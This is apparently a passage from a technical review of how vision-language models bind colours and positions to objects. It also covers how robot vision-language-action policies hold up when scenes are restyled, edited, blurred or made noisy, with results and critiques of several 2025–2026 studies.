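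Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, compare colours with spatial relations. Their benchmark, CASP-VL, changes one word in a caption, such as "red" to "blue" or "on" to "beneath", and never alters the image. They train a probe on the text encoder's output for the original captions, then test it on the changed ones:

score = share of changed captions for which the probe names the new word − chance

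The same test on plain word counts provides a baseline. CLIP scores 0.312 for colour, close to the 0.332 for word counts, but only 0.070 for spatial relations, compared with 0.372 for word counts. The captions usually have five sentences, which makes CLIP's shortfall look larger. When the captions contain only the changed sentence, CLIP keeps 98% of the word-count score for colour and 52% for relations.

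CLIP's summary of a caption therefore loses relations more easily than colours. This result does not show that CLIP attaches the colours to the right objects, because word counts score slightly higher than CLIP without recording which object has which colour. The result also comes mainly from CLIP and SigLIP, another matching model. In LLaVA-1.5, which generates text, the scores for colour and relations were 0.143 and 0.115, too close to tell apart.

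### How text-generating models look up a colour

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) gave Qwen2-VL-7B a grid of coloured shapes and a caption describing all but one of them, and asked it to describe the remaining one. The model's middle layers represent that object's position, and the later layers represent its colour and shape. The model therefore seems to find the position first and then read off the features. In support of this, when Assouel and colleagues swapped the position signals of two objects, the model gave the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time.

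The position signal is weaker when objects share features. In a grid of 16 objects, the model described the missing one correctly 79% of the time when the objects were as distinct as possible, but only 59% when they shared four colours and four shapes. Inserting the position signal from the easier scenes raised accuracy from 59% to 70%, so the weak signal caused about half of the drop.

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) traces where the position signal comes from in five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families. In one experiment, the model sees three coloured squares in a row and has to name the colour of the square to the left or right of the middle one. The researchers took the tokens covering the two outer squares in another picture and inserted them on opposite sides, keeping the colours in place. This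 did not reliably change the answer, but when they also swapped the strips of background around the squares, the model named the colour of the square on the other side.

Much of the information about an object's position therefore lies outside the object. The vision encoder supplies most of this information. When Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's position signal, accuracy fell sharply but stayed above chance, because the language model could partly recover the order without it.

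They then strengthened the position signal in photographs from COCO and asked the models where one object was relative to another. Accuracy rose from 53% to 72% for a small Gemma model and from 60% to 82% for a small Qwen model. This corrected 40% of the Gemma model's errors and 54% of the Qwen model's, compared with 10% and 13% for random changes of the same kind. The researchers tuned the strength separately for each item, which inflates the gains, but accuracy still improved when they chose the strength using other items. The photographs test relations between objects, so the result may not apply to colours.

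Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) report a similar pattern in *Where To Look?*, using another method. They corrupted an image, restored the clean internal values for one token at a time, and measured how much of the original output returned. In CLIP, the amount of recovery correlated only weakly (0.062) with the token's overlap with the target object. In six text-generating models, the correlations were between −0.02 and 0.09. Some influential tokens lay entirely outside the target. However, the overlap measure, intersection over union, can mislead because a patch wholly inside an object 20 patches in size scores only 0.05. Kumar S and colleagues describe the evidence from the larger models as preliminary.

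If the background carries part of the position signal, restyling a whole scene might cause more misplaced colours than editing one object. Turning one mug to wood leaves most of the background tokens nearly unchanged, while a watercolour version alters all of them. However, Cui and colleagues found that a position signal learned from simple two-object photographs worked as well as one learned from COCO at correcting errors in COCO's more complex scenes, which suggests that the signal doesn't depend much on how a scene looks. This evidence is indirect because the two sets contain different scenes, not restyled versions of the same ones.

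Models may also misplace attributes because of how they direct their attention. Haputhanthri and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B search for a target, such as a green T, among 50 coloured letters. The model directed most of its attention to letters that shared the target's colour or its shape. They then trained one version to answer directly and another to give the coordinates, shape and colour of each object before answering. Both were almost perfect on scenes like those in training, which had one target. With more targets, which should make the search easier, only the version that described each object first stayed accurate. Going through the objects one by one resembles what people do, but the researchers had to train the model for each task.

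### Shortcuts and entanglement

A model can also bind features by a method that works only on familiar material. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model trained on text lists of coloured shapes and asked which item went with a given colour. It was perfect on lists of up to eight shapes, but its accuracy averaged 37.2% on longer ones. Interventions showed that it had relied on order, retrieving "the second item" instead of the item that matched the colour. Further training with pictures of the shapes made order less useful, and the model shifted towards matching by content. Its accuracy on the longer text lists rose to 69.5%.

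Buzeta and colleagues call matching by content "symbolic", while Assouel and colleagues use the same word for position markers that are independent of content. The two findings therefore conflict less than the wording suggests. The two main results in the shortcut study show that a model can be perfectly accurate on familiar scenes while using a method that fails as the number of objects grows. Both results come from text questions, so they don't show where a VLM places colours in an image.

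Another kind of shortcut would make judgements about one attribute depend on an unrelated one. Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, used simulators to change one property of the objects, such as colour, while holding the others constant. Their entanglement score is

(1/N) Σ |p̄ − pᵢ| / p̄

where pᵢ is the accuracy with the i-th colour, p̄ is the average over all colours and N is the number of colours. If a model counts correctly 60%, 70% and 80% of the time with three colours, the score is 9.5%. For the effect of colour on counting, scores ranged from 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 17% for Qwen2.5-VL.

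Gao and colleagues interpret these scores as signs that the models represent colour and number together. But the scores are based only on the models' answers, and some colours may stand out less from the background. Random variation also raises the scores, because they sum absolute differences, which can't cancel out.

The studies of internal signals, shortcuts and entanglement vary both the kind of model and the thing they alter:

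| Study | Kind of model | What the researchers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | vision encoders | nothing; they used probes |
| Koishigarina and colleagues | CLIP | captions |
| Garg and Shani | mainly CLIP and SigLIP, also LLaVA | captions |
| Assouel and colleagues | text-generating | internal signals |
| Cui and colleagues | text-generating | internal signals |
| Kumar S and colleagues | CLIP and text-generating | images (noise or blur), then internal signals; also the look of strings in a tracing task |
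| Haputhanthri and colleagues | text-generating | training and internal signals |
| Buzeta and colleagues | text-only and text-generating | training and text lists |
| Gao and colleagues | text-generating | objects in simulated images |

The entanglement study changes only how objects look, but its score doesn't show which object a wrong attribute came from. Kumar S and colleagues also change only appearance, in a task where models trace strings whose shape and connections stay fixed. That task tests whether a model can follow a string, not whether it gives each object the right attribute.

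### Sorting the errors after a restyle

A test of binding when appearance changes could combine the edits with the error labels from *InstaBind-Lite*. For example, a photograph might show four objects in a row: a red mug, a blue mug, a green bowl and a white mug. An editor keeps the outlines but rearranges the colours, making the row a green mug, a white mug, a red bowl and a blue mug. The tester then asks what object is at each location and what colour it is, starting a new conversation each time. For the second location, the right answer is "a white mug".

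| Answer | Type of error |
|---|---|
| a white vase | wrong entity |
| a green mug | wrong location (a neighbour's colour) |
| a red mug | wrong location (a neighbour's colour) |
| a red bowl | wrong location (the whole neighbouring object) |
| a blue mug | wrong location, or a trace of the original colour |
| a purple mug | absent attribute |

A wrong entity is a recognition error. A wrong location is a colour that belongs to another object in the picture, and an absent attribute is a colour that none of the objects has. A wrong location can occur because the model described an object in the wrong place or because it combined features of two objects. Asking for the object as well as the colour helps to separate these causes. Suppose the question is about a mug that is neither red nor green, and the picture also contains a green mug and a red bowl. The answer "a red bowl" correctly describes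 an object in the wrong place, while "a red mug" combines features of two objects. "A green mug" could be either error, because both objects are mugs. Using four different kinds of object would remove the ambiguity, but similar objects make binding harder.

The rearrangement moves every colour two places, so a location's old colour never ends up next to it. If it did, an incomplete edit could look like interference from a neighbour.

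Some wrong-location errors will still come from misread colours. With 11 colour names, a model that misreads a colour at random picks one of ten wrong names. Three of those belong to other objects in the row, so about 30% of its colour errors would look like binding errors. To correct for this, the tester can show each object alone and count a wrong-location error only when the model named that object's colour correctly there.

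The test also needs a restyled version that keeps the original colours, such as a careful watercolour. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% on the photographs to 80% on the watercolours. If wrong-entity errors rise from 3% to 13% and the others stay level, the style has made the objects harder to recognise. If wrong-location errors rise by the same amount instead, and the model still names the objects and colours correctly in isolation, the style has interfered with binding. A rise in absent-attribute errors would be a reason to check the image first, because the editor may have shifted the colours.

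The groups in *InstaBind-Lite* would be a convenient starting point because they already come with boxes, an order and a colour for every object. But rearranging the colours is hard for an editor. Even if each colour change succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be right in only about 81% of the images.

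## Edited scenes in robot evaluation

A robot policy is a program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which engineers make by training a VLM further on recordings of robots at work so that it produces movements instead of text. Robot policies allow two checks that question answering does not. A tester can watch whether the robot's action succeeds or fails, and can rebuild an edited scene on a real table to see whether the robot behaves there as predicted from the edited image.

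### When an edit should change the action

As with answers to questions, a robot's action should stay the same after some edits and change after others. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that recolouring a counter can leave a recorded movement valid, while changing a cup's shape may spoil the grasp. Exact position matters more than in most question answering. If a mug to the left of a kettle moves 10 cm further away, "left of the kettle" is still a correct answer, but the robot has to reach somewhere else.

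Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, built this distinction into training. They made two variants of each camera image, one with a new background and no distracting objects, and one with the target object moved. They then trained the policy to keep its action for the first variant and change it for the second. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised average success under unfamiliar visual changes by 9.1 points for OpenVLA and 16.6 points for π0.5, two widely used VLA policies.

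### Rebuilding an edited scene

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team compared edited scenes with real ones in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The robot has two arms and four cameras. Each test had five steps:

1. The image editor Nano Banana altered a picture from the overhead camera.
2. A version of the video model Veo 2 generated matching views for the other three cameras.
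3. The policy chose its movements, and another version of Veo 2 generated what the cameras would see next. This loop ran for eight seconds.
4. People watched the generated video and judged whether the robot had succeeded.
5. The team rebuilt the edited scene as closely as possible with real objects and ran the same policy on the real robot.

The edits covered four axes of change:

| Axis | Edit | Kind of change |
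|---|---|---|
| Background | a red, green or blue cloth | mostly appearance |
| Small distractor | a soft toy of about 8–10 cm | added object |
| Large distractor | a soft toy of about 25–30 cm | added object |
| Object | an unfamiliar object, which the robot must now handle | added object and new instruction |

Only the cloth comes close to a layout-preserving edit, and even that puts something new on the table. None of the edits changes the surface of the object the robot has to handle. The fourth edit is answer-changing.

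For the policy that did best on ordinary scenes, the generated videos predicted that the toys would do the least harm, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object the most. The trials on the real robot broadly agreed. Across the axes, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86. The team also measured how well the predictions ranked the axes, using the mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × vᵢⱼ

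Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the real success rates for two axes, n is the number of axes, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if the prediction ranks them in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking scores 0, and the result here was 0.06. If the score covers four axes and the prediction swapped only one pair, the real success rates in that pair differed by about 12 percentage points.

The correlation also rests on only four points, and four points of unrelated data would produce a correlation of 0.86 or higher about 7% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it does not establish how much harm a cloth does compared with a toy.

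The team then compared five checkpoints (versions of the policy) along each axis. Predicted and real success rates correlated strongly, especially for the background and the distractors. Every checkpoint did poorly on the object axis, so there was little difference between them to predict. In the videos, many of these failures seemed to happen because the policy reached for a more familiar object. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana.

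The policy's behavior in edited scenes sometimes matched the real robot's in specific ways. In one edited scene, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors, and the real robot did the same when the team rebuilt the scene with props.

### What the agreement can confirm

Each prediction in this study depends on the edited picture, three generated camera views and a generated video, so the agreement supports the whole process rather than the editor alone. The predicted success rates were too low for both edited and unedited scenes, so at least part of the error probably comes from the video model, which sometimes made objects appear from nowhere.

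Other video models overestimate success. The baseline models in *DreamTrue* (2026) often showed a completed task after a failed grasp, and both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they really were. Video models can still rank policies correctly despite such errors. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 across six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. However, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that such agreement depends on which policies researchers test. A new policy may reach situations that the video model handles badly.

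A tester could check the editor more directly, without generated video, by photographing the rebuilt scene from the same angle and asking a VLM the same questions about the photograph and the edited image. If the model finds the mug in the photograph but not in the edit, the editor is the likely cause. This would work for a cloth or a wooden mug, and the tester could imitate night by turning off the lights, but a watercolour style can't be recreated in a physical scene.

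Editing can also make a simulator more realistic. *SPIE* (2025) gave simulated camera frames more lifelike textures and materials. The success of RT-1, an older policy, in simulation then tracked its real-world success more closely. This suggests that surface appearance affects what policies do, even when the objects stay where they are.

### A restyled scene in simulation

In *Beyond Appearance Shifts*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) restyled simulated scenes without changing the task. One task was to pick up a bowl standing on a ramekin, a small dish. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 54% of 200 attempts on the clean scenes and 42% of 200 on the restyled ones. With samples of this size, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22 percentage points.

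The team then added a correction without retraining the policy. A separate program finds the robot, the target and the place where the target should go, and tones down the colour, lighting and texture of everything else. The policy chooses an action for both the original and the filtered frame, and the system blends the two:

final action = (1 − ατ) × original action + ατ × filtered action

The constant α limits the size of the correction. The value τ is high when the two frames look different but have similar content, the two actions differ, and the attempt is in its early stage.

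With this correction, the policy succeeded in 140 of 200 restyled attempts, or 70%. Success on the clean scenes stayed at 108. The correction added 56 successes, although restyling had removed only 24. One possible explanation is that the filtered view is easier than even the clean scene, but the system rarely uses it on clean scenes because τ stays low.

The filter leaves the target unchanged, so much of the harm probably came from the restyled background. This fits the evidence from VLMs that the background carries part of an object's position signal. Blending two predictions could also have helped by itself, but the filter had to find the right regions. Success fell by 18.5 points when the filter used random masks or masks that missed the target.

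It is unclear how much restyling lowers success rates in general. The 108 successes come from what the paper calls a matched-clean subset, but the same table gives another clean result of 194 out of 200. Compared with that result, the drop from restyling would be 55 points instead of 12. Over all ten tasks, the uncorrected policy succeeded in 470 of 500 restyled attempts, or 94%, and the correction raised this only to 482. Three of the tasks also have separate 200-attempt results, with restyled success rates of 42% to 51%. At those rates, these three tasks alone would have produced about 80 failures in the 500 attempts, but all ten tasks together produced only 30. The 200-attempt tests therefore probably used harder conditions.

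As a counterpart to answer-changing edits, Liu and colleagues told π0.5 to pick up a different object, such as orange juice instead of milk. Across four such swaps, it completed the new task in 18 of 800 attempts and the old one in 712. A policy that repeats a familiar movement regardless of the instruction could look very robust to restyling. A second correction, which adjusts the action to fit the instruction, raised success on the new tasks to 548 of 800.

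### Noise and blur can stop a policy completely

*StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to the visual input of simulated robots. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Spatial, the same set of ten tasks, each based on 500 attempts. The noise and blur are both Gaussian, at severity 3 or 5 out of 5.

| Policy | Clean | Noise, 3 | Noise, 5 | Blur, 3 | Blur, 5 |
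|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 80.0% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% | 98.4% | 29.8% | 41.4% | 0.0% |
| VLA-Adapter | 96.0% | 98.2% | 32.4% | 89.2% | 3.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.6% | 90.4% | 67.8% | 86.8% | 46.6% |
| StableVLA | 96.2% | 96.0% | 74.0% | 91.6% | 49.4% |

OpenVLA failed every attempt at blur severity 3, while π0.5 failed every attempt only at severity 5. StableVLA adds a component to VLA-Adapter, between the visual encoder and the language model, designed to filter out noise. It needed no extra training data, so the design of this connection can make a large difference.

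Both studies tested OpenVLA-OFT on these tasks, which allows a rough comparison between restyling and blur. The model succeeded in 94% of restyled attempts across all ten tasks, but in only 46.6% with the strongest blur. However, the two teams used separately trained versions, and nobody matched the strength of the blur to that of the restyling.

A policy can still succeed under strong corruption. At severity 5, π0.5 succeeded in 98.0% of attempts after a brightness change and 96.0% under the elastic transform. The elastic transform was one of the most harmful corruptions for the models in *VLM-RobustBench*, so ranking corruptions by how much they harm VLMs may not predict how they rank for policies.

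Results differed again on a real robot, where π0.5 succeeded every time at a pick-and-place task with clean images. Its success rate fell to about 37% with noise added to the camera images (averaged over severities 2 to 4) and 83% with defocus blur (severities 3 to 5). It fell to 90% when the team smeared oil on the camera lens and to 70% when they covered the lens with plastic. Each setting had only ten trials, so one attempt changes a setting's success rate by 10 percentage points.

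### Changing only what the VLM sees

When a policy fails in an altered scene, it is hard to tell whether its vision or its control failed. Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-Guided Experience Replay*, separated the two in a simple grid game where an agent must find a key and open a door. The agent receives the state of the game directly and never sees images. A small VLM reviews clips of the agent's past attempts and selects those that show progress, and the agent then practises on these more often.

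The researchers altered only the frames shown to the VLM. In one version, they swapped the pictures of objects, so that a key might look like lava and a door like a box. In the other, they replaced every object with an abstract pattern. A program redrew the objects in place, so the layout could not shift. Both changes slowed learning and made the results less consistent. With the abstract patterns, the agent did no better than with a standard method that uses no VLM.

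The VLM's judgements therefore depended on what the objects looked like as well as how things moved around the grid. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a VLM that correctly sees lava where the game has a key will misjudge the agent's progress, and a person new to the game couldn't recognise a key in an abstract pattern either.

The study measures the agent's success instead of the VLM's accuracy, and the agent can tolerate some VLM mistakes. In a separate test, the researchers moved a random 25% of the VLM's "progress" labels to other clips, and the agent still learned the game every time. When they moved 50%, average success fell to 40%. The altered pictures probably caused many wrong judgements.

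### When the VLM is right and the robot fails

A policy can fail in a scene that its underlying VLM would describe correctly. One cause is fine-tuning on a narrow set of recordings. If the robot in the recordings always picks up the salad dressing from the same place, the policy can learn the movement without learning to look for the bottle. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a policy still reached for the usual spot after the researchers removed the bottle, and it made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) argues that training only on actions gradually weakens the link the VLM had learned between words and objects.

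A model may still encode an instruction that it doesn't follow. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked robot policies for a visible object other than the scene's usual target, but the policies mostly picked up the usual target. The policies' internal action predictions still changed when the instruction changed. VLMs that answer in text can also encode information without using it.

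Errors also accumulate, because a policy has to keep choosing movements, whereas a VLM answers a question once. Suppose an attempt needs eight decisions, each is good enough 95% of the time, and one bad decision ruins the attempt. If the decisions are independent, the robot succeeds 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of the time. If a new style lowers the rate for each decision to 90%, success falls to 43%, so a loss of 5 points per decision becomes a loss of 23 points overall. Real policies can recover from some mistakes, which makes the effect smaller.

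Finally, a robot needs to locate objects more precisely than most questions require. A gripper that opens 9 cm has only half a centimetre to spare on each side of a mug 8 cm wide. The strict box scoring in *RoboStressBench* comes closer to testing this precision than a multiple-choice question does.

The share of failures caused by choosing the wrong task or object, rather than by poor handling, varies between tests. In *From Intention to Execution* (2025), most policies built on VLMs showed the right intention in 80% to 100% of cases but completed far fewer tasks. In the real-robot tests of *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025), the system had marked the correct object in every relevant view in 49.1% of failures. But in one test in *APT* (2026), π0.5 failed all 20 attempts because it chose the wrong task or object.

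A tester who wants to learn about recognition or attribute grounding should record which object the robot reaches for, as well as whether it succeeds. If a restyled scene contains a red mug and a blue mug, and the instruction is to pick up the red one, reaching for the blue mug suggests a grounding error, but dropping the red mug does not. The mugs should swap places in half the trials, because otherwise a policy that has memorised the red mug's position would seem to distinguish the mugs by colour.
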